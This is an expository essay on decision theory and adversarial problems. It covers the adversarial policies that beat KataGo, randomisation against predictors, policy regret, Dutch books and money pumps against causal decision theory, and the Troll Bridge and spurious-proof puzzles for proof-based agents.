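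In the board game Go, researchers have measured what can happen when a program is public and someone gains by exploiting its mistakes. The program, KataGo, is open source and plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could easily beat it, because it had learned to provoke one kind of blunder rather than to play Go well. Its main attack was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capture the ring, which KataGo failed to recognise was in danger.

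Wang and colleagues also tried the attack on other strong Go programs. Without further training, it won a small share of games against them, and a human expert who learned the method could beat several such programs without a computer's help. These results make it harder to dismiss the attacker as a freak opponent that ordinary play would never produce, even if likelihood is all that matters.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions from the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

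An exploit that also works on programs its builder never studied cannot depend only on the details of one design. It is also more likely to turn up, since someone may discover it while playing against any program that shares the weakness. An evil problem doesn't transfer in this way, because a builder who wants to defeat a different procedure usually has to write a new game.

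## Whether choosing at random protects an agent

Tossing a coin gives an agent some protection against a game built to defeat one procedure. To build such a game, the builder has to work out what the procedure will choose, and a coin toss seems to prevent that. The theorem about modal theories does not rule out this defense. How well it protects the agent depends on what the builder can find out, and on whether we look at the agent's own winnings or compare them with somebody else's.

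### What the builder can see

Matching pennies is the simplest game for testing this. The builder hides a penny, heads up or tails up, and the agent calls "heads" or "tails". A correct call wins $1 and a wrong one wins nothing. An agent who calls heads with probability p wins with probability p if the penny is heads up, and with probability 1 − p if it is tails up. A builder who knows p chooses the side that gives the agent the lower chance of winning, so an agent who calls heads 60% of the time wins 40% of the time. If p is one half, the agent wins half the time whichever side the builder chooses.

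The builder might know the agent's code, the probabilities with which it chooses, or the choice it will actually make.

| What the builder knows | Chance of winning for an agent who always makes the same call | Chance of winning for an agent who tosses a private fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code | 0 | 1/2 |
| The agent's probabilities | 0 | 1/2 |
| The call the agent will actually make | 0 | 0 |

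A coin is private if the builder can neither observe nor reproduce the toss. Many computer programs have no private coin because they calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. A builder who has the code and the seed can calculate every choice in advance.

Research on AI agents that simulate one another has used both assumptions. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), a player who gives up some of its payoff to simulate another agent learns what that agent will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) calls this assumption often unrealistic, because an AI system may have a source of randomness that the simulator cannot predict. An agent playing matching pennies against a simulator would never win under the 2023 assumption, but could win half the time if it had such a source.

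### Why the coin does not bring the victim level with her rivals

Suppose Omega works out how likely any given player is to take each box, and puts a prize in the box that player is least likely to take. With two boxes, a player who chooses by tossing a fair coin wins half the time, and nobody can do better in this game.

The ten-box game in *Problematic Problems for TDT* removes that parity because the forecast is always of what a follower of TDT would do, whoever is playing. Benya_Fallenstein put the same game to Christiano. In this version, $1,000,000 is in whichever of the ten boxes a follower of TDT is least likely to take, or in the first such box if several tie.

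An agent that follows TDT does best by taking each box with probability 1/10. All ten boxes then tie, so the money goes into box 1, and the agent finds it one time in ten, for an average of $100,000. Any agent that doesn't follow TDT can work this out, take box 1 and get $1,000,000.

A follower of TDT can't improve her chances by favoring box 1. If she takes it with probability 19% and each of the others with probability 9%, the money goes in box 2, and she finds it only 9% of the time. With a thousand boxes, her average winnings would fall to $1,000, while the outsider would still win every time.

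The game is extensional, since box 1 pays the same to everyone who takes it, and it has no penalty for choosing at random. But the outsider's certainty depends on Omega calculating TDT's probabilities exactly. If Omega instead ran 10,000 simulations and counted the choices, each box would be chosen about 1,000 times, give or take roughly 30, and luck would determine which was chosen least. An outsider who did not know the counts could not identify that box, so she too would win about one time in ten.

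In DP(XDT), choosing at random can even cost the victim money. Skalse considers the case in which XDT permits taking either box. The opaque box is then empty, so a follower of XDT who takes it with probability p averages (1 − p) × $1,000. If she tosses a fair coin, she averages $500, while a rival who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. A follower who always takes the transparent box does as well as the rival, but XDT doesn't require her to. (Skalse also remarks that a follower who was certain to take the opaque box would find $2,000 in it. This conflicts with his own rule, under which the box is empty whenever XDT permits taking it.)

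### Forecasting the same opponent many times

A randomising agent can get a stronger guarantee if she plays repeatedly and learns from the results. Suppose that in each of T rounds a forecaster predicts heads or tails, and an adversary then chooses the outcome. If the forecaster uses a deterministic rule, the adversary can run the rule and choose the opposite, so the forecaster is wrong in all T rounds. *Online Prediction* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2008) explains this in presenting an impossibility result by Thomas Cover.

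Suppose two other people never change their forecasts, one always predicting heads and the other always predicting tails. Exactly one of them is wrong in each round, so over T rounds they make T errors between them, and the better of them makes at most T/2. Over 1,000 rounds, the forecaster makes 1,000 errors and the better constant forecast makes at most 500. The forecaster's regret is the difference, which is at least 500 here.

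A forecaster who randomises can keep her regret far smaller. Cover proved in 1965 which error totals are achievable, and Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016) extend his result to more practical problems in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification*. Suppose the target for the number of errors may depend on the sequence of outcomes, but changing one outcome changes the target by at most 1. According to the lemma as stated in Sridharan's slides, some randomised rule keeps its expected number of errors within the target on every sequence if and only if the target, averaged over all sequences, is at least half the number of rounds. The average can't be lower, because every forecaster would be wrong half the time on average if the outcomes came from a fair coin.

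Two rounds are enough to see this work. The better constant forecast makes no errors if the outcomes match and one if they differ, which averages 0.5 over the four possible sequences. Half the number of rounds is 1, so the target must allow an extra 0.5. The following rule meets it:

1. Toss a coin for the first forecast.
2. For the second forecast, repeat whatever outcome came up first.

If the outcomes match, the forecaster expects 0.5 errors, and if they differ, she expects 1.5. Either way, her regret is 0.5. The same calculation gives a regret of about 13 over 1,000 rounds and about 400 over a million. Regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

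The guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the forecaster's rule, her current probabilities and everything that has happened so far, as long as he chooses each outcome without knowing how her coin lands in that round. If he sees the toss first, he can again make her wrong every time.

Even with low regret, she can do worse than some rivals, because regret here compares her only with constant forecasts. If the adversary builds the sequence as in the proof of Putnam's result, she is wrong at least half the time on average, while an outsider who repeats the adversary's calculations is right in every round.

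### Opponents who react to what the agent did

Regret can also be misleading when an opponent responds to the agent's earlier moves. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, which copies her last move. If she always defects, she gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 102. If she always cooperates, she gets 200.

Ordinary regret gives the opposite ranking. It compares what a player earned with what a different constant choice would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. The defector faced one cooperation and 99 defections, and cooperating against those moves would have earned 2, so she has no regret. The cooperator faced 100 cooperations, against which defecting would have earned 300, so her regret is 100. But nobody could have earned that 300, because tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first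 defection.

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) propose a measure called policy regret, which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted if the agent had acted differently. Let x₁, …, xₜ be the agent's actions up to round t, and let y be some fixed action. Let fₜ be the loss in round t, which may depend on all her actions so far.

- Ordinary regret adds up fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) over all rounds.
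- Policy regret adds up fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − fₜ(y, …, y) over all rounds.

For both measures, we average over the agent's random choices and compare her with the best y. The two measures agree if the opponent ignores her past actions. If we count lost payoffs as losses, the defector's policy regret against tit-for-tat is 98 and the cooperator's is zero. A causal decision theorist has no objection to policy regret here, because the agent's earlier moves cause the opponent's later ones.

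Arora and colleagues prove that randomising cannot keep policy regret low against every opponent. Any procedure takes some first action, y, with a probability p greater than zero. The builder writes a game in which the first round carries no loss. If the agent's first action was y, she loses 1 in every later round whatever she does, and otherwise she loses nothing. Over T rounds, her expected loss is p × (T − 1), while someone who always takes a different action loses nothing. An agent who starts by tossing a fair coin therefore loses an average of 499.5 over 1,000 rounds. Her ordinary regret is zero, because all her options have the same loss within each round. The builder only has to know the probabilities and remember how the coin landed, not foresee the toss.

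Arora and colleagues also describe a game that resembles a repeated ten-box game. Its target is EXP3, a popular learning algorithm that assigns a probability to each of k options and adjusts the probabilities according to its past losses. The adversary runs the same calculations and sets the loss on each option equal to the probability EXP3 gives it. EXP3 drifts towards choosing evenly and loses about 1/k per round, or about 100,000 over a million rounds with ten options. For a player who always picks the same option, the loss per round shrinks towards zero, because the adversary's calculations keep recording losses on that option and lowering its probability.

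An agent can do better against an opponent whose reactions depend only on her last m actions. Arora and colleagues have her repeat each action for a batch of more than m rounds and feed the batch's average loss to an ordinary learning algorithm. Only the first m rounds of a batch can be affected by what she did before it. With EXP3, policy regret grows no faster than the number of rounds to the power 2/3, so its average per round again shrinks towards zero. This works against tit-for-tat, which responds only to her last move, but not against an opponent who never forgets a first mistake.

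### Predictors who penalise a coin toss

Philosophers who want to test a theory with a predictor often make randomising costly or impossible. Nozick did so in the footnote where the predictor leaves the box empty for coin-tossers. In Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014), as Lu describes it in *On Dicing with Death*, Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow, and a merchant offers, for a small fee, to settle her choice by a coin toss. Death can predict whether she will accept the offer but not how the coin will land.

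Let survival be worth 10 and death 0. Buying the toss gives her an even chance of survival, worth 5 minus the fee, while choosing a city herself almost certainly means meeting Death. EDT therefore recommends buying. CDT never does, because it treats Death's location as settled. The values it gives the two cities then add up to 10, so at least one city is worth 5 or more, which is better than 5 minus the fee. Ahmed takes this to refute CDT, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* also treats the case as a genuine counterexample.

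*Dicing with death*, a blog post on Ahmed's article, replies that the result depends on what else Death can predict. If a follower of CDT leans towards Damascus, she comes to expect Death there, which makes Aleppo look better, and vice versa. She ends up evenly undecided, so something in her has to break the tie, and it may work like a private coin that costs nothing.

| What Death can predict | Average for a follower of CDT | Average for a follower of EDT |
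|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the merchant's coin | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the merchant's coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument depends on the third row, where Death can foresee how the agent's indecision will end but not how the merchant's coin will land. The post argues that even there CDT may not recommend staying undecided. An undecided agent expects to die, so any definite choice looks better to her, and no choice or state of indecision is stable. Lu questions whether the third row makes sense without an account of how Death predicts, and argues that the coin's appeal becomes doubtful once we supply one.

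In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells penalise randomising more severely. In their game, the Frustrater, an agent may take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. A reliable predictor has divided the $100 between the boxes to frustrate her. The last row of the table adds an option that Spencer and Wells exclude.

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected the envelope |
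|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Agent takes box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Agent takes the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Agent tosses a fair coin between A and B | $50 on average | $50 on average | $50 on average |

Spencer and Wells think that a rational agent takes the envelope. CDT never recommends it, because the expected contents of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. But choosing a box by tossing a private coin would also be worth $50 on average, whatever the Frustrater did. So Spencer and Wells stipulate in a note that the agent cannot randomise, or that the Frustrater is very good at detecting randomisation and punishes it severely. The envelope holds $40, so any fine above $10 would make it better than the coin. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, double the money in the boxes and find the envelope just as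 appealing. The coin would then average $100, so the fine would have to exceed $60.

Cases of this kind need some such stipulation. By a standard result in game theory, if an option is not best under any beliefs the agent could have, then some random mixture of the other options has a higher expected payoff in every state. So whenever CDT rejects a safe option regardless of the agent's beliefs, randomizing with a free and private coin would have a higher expected payoff than the safe option.

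Spencer and Wells also offer a more realistic example that needs no punishment. A commuter can take a ferry or one of two highways, and she expects most commuters to choose as she does. Suppose the ferry takes 31 minutes, one highway takes 30 and the other takes 90. Tossing a coin between the highways then averages 60 minutes. But a follower of CDT would also take the ferry unless she were more than 98% sure which highway was clear, so this example is much less of a problem for CDT than the Frustrater is.

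In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) suggests that the envelope appeals to people because it is safe. He uses a version of CDT that gives less weight to good outcomes the agent might miss. If she thinks it 50% likely that the predictor expected the envelope and 25% likely that it expected each box, either box is worth $31.25 to her under one such weighting. A coin toss between the boxes has the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities, so it is also worth $31.25. She prefers the envelope even if nobody punishes randomising.

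### Whether the coin belongs to the agent

If the Frustrater fines people for tossing a coin, the game is not extensional, for the same reason that Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem is not, so the penalty is unfair by that standard. A defender could answer that tossing a coin is a separate act, like paying the merchant in Ahmed's case, and that everyone who does it pays the same fine. If we instead stipulate that the agent has no coin, nobody is punished, but the agent still loses an option that would have been better than the envelope.

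The dispute is about whether private randomness is part of the agent or something the rules of the game can allow or rule out. To make the question precise, we can write the game as a program that takes the agent's code as input. In matching pennies, the program can run that code once to predict her call and again to get it. If each run draws fresh random digits, a fair coin wins half the time. If both runs use the same digits, the prediction is always right and she never wins. The agent's code is identical in both versions, so her procedure alone can't determine which version is the proper test.

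If the random digits come from a device the agent carries, a builder who reads them knows more than a description of her procedure, and a fine for using them penalises the way she decides. If the game supplies the digits, withholding them is no more unfair than offering two boxes instead of three. Whether the Frustrater can fairly exclude the coin therefore depends on where the digits come from. This distinction doesn't help TDT in the ten-box game, where a follower of TDT may keep and use her private coin without penalty, and the outsider who takes box 1 still wins ten times as often as she does.

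## When a game built against one procedure exposes a real fault

A follower of TDT who loses the ten-box game has done as well as she can, but losing a game designed with the loser in mind is not always excusable. Someone who pays a swindler $20 for a $10 note has made a mistake, however carefully the swindler picked her. A gap in winnings alone therefore does little to show whether the loser was at fault. Philosophers who study betting apply a stricter test by asking whether the agent accepted a loss that she could have foreseen and refused.

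### Losses that need no inside knowledge

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee an agent a net loss, even though she finds the price of each bet acceptable. Frank Ramsey introduced the idea in 1926, and philosophers have since used it to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The argument assumes that an agent who gives a claim probability p will pay p dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true.

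Suppose an agent gives probability 0.51 to rain tomorrow and 0.51 to no rain (the numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*). A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for $0.51 | $1 | $0 |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for $0.51 | $0 | $1 |
| Net result after paying $1.02 | −$0.02 | −$0.02 |

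The bookmaker needs only her prices, not a weather forecast, to earn his two cents. She could have found the loss herself by adding up those prices.

Now take a second agent, who gives heads and tails 0.5 each. The coin has already landed tails, and only the bookmaker has seen it. He sells her a ticket on heads for 50 cents, and she loses all of it. This is 25 times what the first agent lost, but it is no sign of bad judgement. The same ticket would have won if the coin had landed heads, and no combination of tickets at her prices loses both ways. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, makes the general point that a bookmaker who knows every outcome can fleece an agent in the circumstances that actually hold, but cannot expose her to a loss come what may. (If she knew that he had seen the coin and was choosing which ticket to sell, his offer would itself be evidence, and she would be foolish to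 ignore it.)

In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) finds the same pattern in money pumps, which exploit preferences that run in a circle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with A, pays a cent to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She ends up with A again, three cents poorer, and the trader knew nothing that she didn't. An agent who foresees the whole series of trades might refuse to start, so *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* constructs a pump intended to work even on her.

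Inside knowledge can also be mathematical. Suppose an agent must price a ticket that pays $1 if a complicated statement is true. The statement is a theorem, but she has no idea whether it is true. If she quotes 50 cents, a bookmaker who has seen the proof can buy the ticket from her and win 50 cents in every possible circumstance. She could not have foreseen this loss, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a middling degree of confidence may be more reasonable for her. A logically certain loss therefore exposes a real fault only if the agent could have foreseen it.

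She must also be free to refuse the bets. Hájek notes that someone with incoherent prices can turn down every bet when she sees a bookmaker approaching, so her prices may never cost her anything. But if she could have refused and took the bets anyway, her loss is stronger evidence of a real fault.

Finally, the loss must be one that a different procedure would avoid. Hájek points out that everyone who breaks any given rule will eventually die, but this is no reason to obey the rule, since those who obey it will die too. For betting prices, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that an agent whose prices obey the laws of probability is safe from Dutch books made at those prices.

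Rabinowicz adds that all such arguments work only on an agent who decides about each offer separately. If the first agent had considered both tickets together, she would have seen that she was paying $1.02 for $1. He therefore reads the arguments as conditional advice to anyone who can't or won't decide everything at once, which includes most people whose decisions are spread over time.

### Two boxes for sale

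Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes an offer that meets most of these conditions. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no coin or other random device whose outcome she can't predict.

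If he buys a box, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted this and left it empty. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so paying $1 for it loses him 25 cents on average. If he declines, he loses nothing. EDT and the other theories that recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem recommend declining.

Under CDT, he should buy. The contents are already fixed, so he values each box by how likely he thinks it is to be full, without treating his purchase as evidence of what is inside. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither.

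- Box 1 is full unless she expected him to buy it, so its probability of being full is p₀ + p₂.
- For the same reason, the probability for box 2 is p₀ + p₁.
- The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1.

At least one box is therefore at least 50% likely to be full. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50, and the expected gain from buying it is at least 50 cents. This holds whatever the buyer believes about the prediction.

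The seller does not need inside knowledge to profit, even though she fills the boxes in the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this with a version in which a third party makes the prediction, fills the boxes and hands them over closed. The seller then knows exactly as much about the contents as the buyer, and her profit is the same. The buyer also knows about the forecast and how reliable it is, which answers the objection that the profit still depends on it. In the coin example, the bookmaker and the agent disagreed about what the ticket was worth. Here the buyer agrees with the seller as soon as he has paid, because he then treats his purchase as a fact about himself and concludes that his box is worth 75 cents. He could have predicted this change of mind before he paid.

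The loss so far is only an average, since one buyer in four gains $2. Defenders of CDT might also say that the meaning of "average" for a predictable agent is what's in dispute. Letting the buyer return the box for a small fee once he regrets it would not make the loss certain if he foresaw the return, because then he would not buy in the first place. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay, and he can't bind himself on Monday to decline on Tuesday.

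A follower of CDT knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday. He can't yet control that purchase, so he judges it as an onlooker would and expects to lose 25 cents. Paying 20 cents to avoid the purchase is sensible, and a follower of EDT who expected to be using CDT on Tuesday would pay too. But the CDT follower is then certain to lose 20 cents, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

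*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a blog post on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, explains why this should trouble causal theorists in particular. The usual case for two-boxing rests on the principle that one should never choose an act if one knows of a specific alternative that would leave one better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. The buyer knows that paying on Monday leaves him 20 cents worse off than refusing twice would.

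Anyone who can predict followers of CDT has a reason to make them this offer, because their money goes to the person who sets up the game. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a causal theorist therefore can't dismiss the game as something she will never meet. She can dismiss Newcomb's problem that way, since nobody profits from handing out millions.

### How causal theorists can reply

A follower of CDT might say that she shouldn't act on her first calculation. As she leans towards one box, she gains evidence that the seller left it empty, so she should keep revising her estimates until they settle. But there is no choice on which they can settle. The table shows what she would think each $1 box was worth if she were sure of her choice.

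| She is sure that she will | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | $0.75 | At least $2.25 |
| Buy box 2 | At least $2.25 | $0.75 |
| Decline | At least $2.25 | At least $2.25 |

In every row, some other choice looks better, so none of her three options is what ratificationism calls ratifiable. As in Ahmed's game with Death, she might end up sure that she will buy a box but evenly torn over which one. Each box is then worth at least $1.50 to her, so she buys one. If the seller can predict with 75% accuracy how she breaks the tie, she still loses 25 cents on average, but she gains 50 cents on average if the seller does no better than chance.

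The seller needs very little foresight, though. With 51% accuracy, she could put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. A follower of CDT would still value at least one box at $1.01 or more, but the box he bought would be worth, on average, 0.49 × $2.02, or about 99 cents. Most people are more predictable than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

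A private coin would protect the buyer completely, and ratificationism would tell her to use it. Ordinary CDT never ranks tossing a coin above both boxes, so an agent who breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and she loses her money. To make CDT lose even when its followers toss coins, Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that the seller can see the toss and then empties the boxes. Tossing would now cause a loss, so CDT advises against it and the buyer picks a box outright. This answer is weaker than the others because the modified game punishes a way of deciding, as the Frustrater does. But the argument doesn't depend on it, because a computer program whose code the seller has read may have no private coin, and it would be strange to conclude that such a program cannot follow CDT.

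Another defence is that people who are deliberating should regard their own acts as evidentially independent of the past, a view that Schwarz attributes to some philosophers in *A dutch book against CDT?*. While the buyer is deciding, he may not treat buying a box as a sign that it is empty, so even EDT would value the boxes as CDT does. This doesn't prevent the loss, and it makes EDT buyers lose too, because the seller's predictions are as accurate as before. It also seems that the buyer would still pay on Monday. He is not yet deciding about the boxes then, so he may treat Tuesday's purchase as evidence, unless the ban extends to choices he will make later.

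One could also say that CDT was never meant for such cases, so they don't test it fairly. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that many causal theorists will want to say this, since the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best.

The remaining replies change the theory. A follower of CDT could carry out on Tuesday whatever plan she would have wanted to commit herself to on Monday. She would then refuse to pay the 20 cents, because declining both offers beats paying. But this change doesn't help with the original offer, where there is no earlier decision, and it makes her choices depend on trivial events. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The best plan as of Thursday is to take one box, so she should leave $1,000 behind on Saturday only if she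 had a decision to make about a peppermint on Thursday.

Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about letting the buyer hold several sets of probabilities at once. Under one set, box 1 is probably empty, and under another, box 2 is. If she judges each option by the set that is worst for it, neither box is worth its $1 price, so she declines. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because they bring $1,000 more under every set. Solomon's risk-averse version of CDT can also lead her to decline. If she squares the probability of finding the $3, a box that is 50% likely to be full is worth only 75 cents to her.

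Both remedies have the same weakness. Once a buyer has decided to decline, she has good evidence that the seller predicted this and filled both boxes. Each box is then at least 75% likely to be full, which makes it worth about $1.69 even to the risk-averse buyer, so she wants to buy again. To keep declining, she has to take seriously the possibility that a box is probably empty, even though her own decision is now evidence against it. A follower of EDT also declines two boxes that are probably full, but she avoids this difficulty because she thinks that if she buys one, it is probably empty.

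### The troll under the bridge

An agent can also go wrong without paying anybody, as in a game described in Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0.

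In the simplest version, the agent is a close relative of modal UDT. It searches PA (Peano arithmetic) for proofs about the payoff of each act, does the act with the highest proved payoff, and wades if it finds no proof. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, as almost everyone believes, the bridge would hold. But the agent proves the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", which we can call D.

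1. Suppose that PA proves D and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing brings something better than −10. This proof and the proof of D together imply that the agent does not cross, so PA proves that it does not.
3. PA can also check that the agent found its proof and that its program then crosses, so PA proves that it does cross. PA has now proved a contradiction.
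4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10, just as D says.
5. These steps show that if PA proves D, then D is true. PA can carry out the steps itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves D.

The agent finds the proof of D. It also finds the easy proof that wading brings 0, so it wades. The argument doesn't assume that everything PA proves is true, which PA could not establish. *Pitfalls with Proofs* insists, in reply to a critic, that the argument shows only that the one statement about the bridge is true if PA proves it.

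The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. Because this agent acts only on proofs, Demski doesn't blame it for wading, but he objects to its reasons. The agent ought to be unsure what would happen on the bridge, but it is certain of disaster and reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

In a second version, the odd reasoning becomes a harmful mistake. This agent assigns probabilities and weighs risks, but it gives probability zero to anything that logic refutes. It also follows what Demski calls the chicken rule, immediately taking any action it is certain it won't take. The rule is meant to stop the agent from proving that it won't cross, since such a proof would let it trivially prove anything about what would happen if it did. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

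Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing brings −10. It would then never cross for the payoff, so if it crossed, the chicken rule must have been the cause, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The proof would therefore be correct, and Löb's theorem again shows that such a proof exists, so the agent becomes certain that crossing brings −10. Even if the explosion lost the agent only a millionth of a unit, it would still give up a gain of 10 to avoid it. Demski says this can happen even to an agent that learns from experience. It may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again.

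### Unfair troll or faulty reasoning

Some supporters of proof-based decision theory think the agent reasons well and the troll is unfair. One commenter on the post restated the agent's argument so that it sounds sane. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge will blow up.

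Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she thinks that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she decides against it. She mistakenly treats the move as evidence about her skill before working out whether it is good. In the discussion, Demski conceded that a player with independent reasons to doubt her skill may reasonably avoid difficult lines. He still objected to rejecting a move when the only reason to think it foolish is that one would have to be a fool to make it.

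Another commenter suggested that the agent's conclusion is the right one for a spectator. Someone who knows the program and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion, but the agent has to compare acts that it has not yet chosen. This seems right, and the same division separates EDT from CDT. Demski describes proof-based theory as a form of EDT, since both evaluate an act by adding it to what the agent knows and looking at what follows.

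The troll is changed to suit the agent, which gives some support to the charge of unfairness. If the agent's program crosses by default when it finds no proof, the argument above fails, and Demski repairs it by changing what the troll punishes. He defends this by requiring that a theory's own supporters agree that the punished reason is a bad one. A believer in proofs can hardly object to a troll that punishes inconsistency. A troll that punished anyone who crossed despite a proof that crossing is bad would not meet this requirement in general, because that rule assumes such proofs are the right guide to action.

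Demski also gives an example of a troll that exposes no real fault. Many learning programs try actions at random and repeat those that bring rewards. A troll could blow up the bridge whenever such a program crossed as an experiment. The program might never learn to cross, but it would be reacting sensibly to its experience, much as a person stops touching a stove that burns her every time. Demski regards this as merely messing with the program.

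The second version of Troll Bridge makes it hard to deny that the agent's reasoning is faulty. The agent can weigh risks, so it doesn't need certainty, and its answer would stay the same even if its designers told it the odds that its logic is sound. It is less clear what should replace this reasoning. One commenter proposed that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. But the proof is short, and an agent that stops early enough to miss it may stop before its other conclusions are reliable. Demski prefers agents that learn what to expect from their actions by taking them, and that keep these expectations even when a proof contradicts them. He accepts that, on this view, an agent's expectations about its actions need not always follow logic.

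### A valid proof that misleads

A game with no troll shows what can go wrong when an agent relies on proofs that another program selects. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, act 1 yields 5 and any other act yields 10. The program searches for proofs and gives one to the agent. If the proof is valid and shows that some act is best, the agent takes that act.

The malicious searcher looks for a proof of the statement "act 1 pays 5, and any other act pays at most 5". If it finds one, the agent does act 1 and gets 5. The second half of the statement is then true by default, because the agent does nothing else. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem, it is provable. The agent checks the proof, finds no error, and takes 5 when it could have had 10.

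The searcher has not lied and knows nothing about the payoffs that the agent doesn't. The agent could have ignored the proof and compared the payoffs itself. According to the post, this can also happen without malice. If proving that the other acts pay 10 takes a long calculation, the honest proof will be long while the misleading one stays short, so a searcher that starts with short proofs will find the misleading one first. Modal UDT avoids this problem in extensional games because it looks for proofs of the best outcome first and has only true axioms. The fault is therefore in a particular way of using proofs, and a designer can correct it.

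### Giving an evil problem an exit

These cases differ from evil problems in what the victim could have done. The difference is easiest to see if we turn DP(XDT) into a sale. A single box costs $1, and anyone may decline to buy it. The box contains $3 if XDT does not permit buying it, and is otherwise empty.

Suppose XDT is EDT. A follower who knows her own theory reasons that if she bought the box, EDT must have permitted it, so the box would be empty. She declines and keeps her dollar. Someone who follows a rival theory can buy the box and gain $2, so the builder has let someone else do better than her but has not taken any of her money. Even CDT is hard to exploit with one box, because a CDT follower who expects CDT to permit the purchase will think the box is empty and won't buy it. Oesterheld and Conitzer need two boxes so that at least one always looks worth buying.

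The seller predicts whoever is buying and doesn't need a copy of CDT. A follower of EDT faces the same rule and loses nothing, and anyone who stops buying the boxes is safe from every seller who uses the scheme. Someone who abandons XDT because of DP(XDT) gains much less, since whatever theory she adopts has an evil problem of its own. She is like Hájek's rule-breaker who hopes to avoid death by obeying the rule.

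CDT's rivals may be exploitable too. In 2015, Conitzer published a Dutch book against followers of EDT, based on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about memory loss. In Wells's example, a follower of EDT pays $2,000 to avoid looking at a light. If these arguments are sound, they count against EDT for the same reason that the two boxes count against CDT.

Troll Bridge is closer to an evil problem. Nobody takes the agent's money, the simple version applies the same payoff rule to everyone, and the troll has to change when the agent does. But a follower of XDT who leaves the fuller box behind in DP(XDT) can know exactly how much is in it, whereas the agent at the bridge turns back because it is certain of an explosion that would not have happened.
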